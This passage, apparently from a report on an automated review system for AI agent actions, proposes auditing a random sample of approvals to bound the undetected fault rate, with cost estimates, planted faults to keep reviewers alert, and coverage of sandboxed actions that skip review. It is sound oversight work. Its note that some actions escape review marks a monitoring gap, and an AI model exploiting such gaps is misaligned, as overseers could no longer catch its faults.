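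Checking a random sample of approvals could put an upper limit on that number. If reviewers found no faults in 3,000 randomly chosen approvals, the rate of detectable faults would probably be below one in 1,000. At one minute per approval and $100 an hour, the checks would cost $5,000. Some approvals would take longer to judge, and the sample would need planted faults to keep reviewers alert, since nearly all the approvals would be harmless. The sample should also include some actions that skip review, such as the 9,280 inside OpenAI's sandbox, because Auto-review's records contain no verdicts on them.
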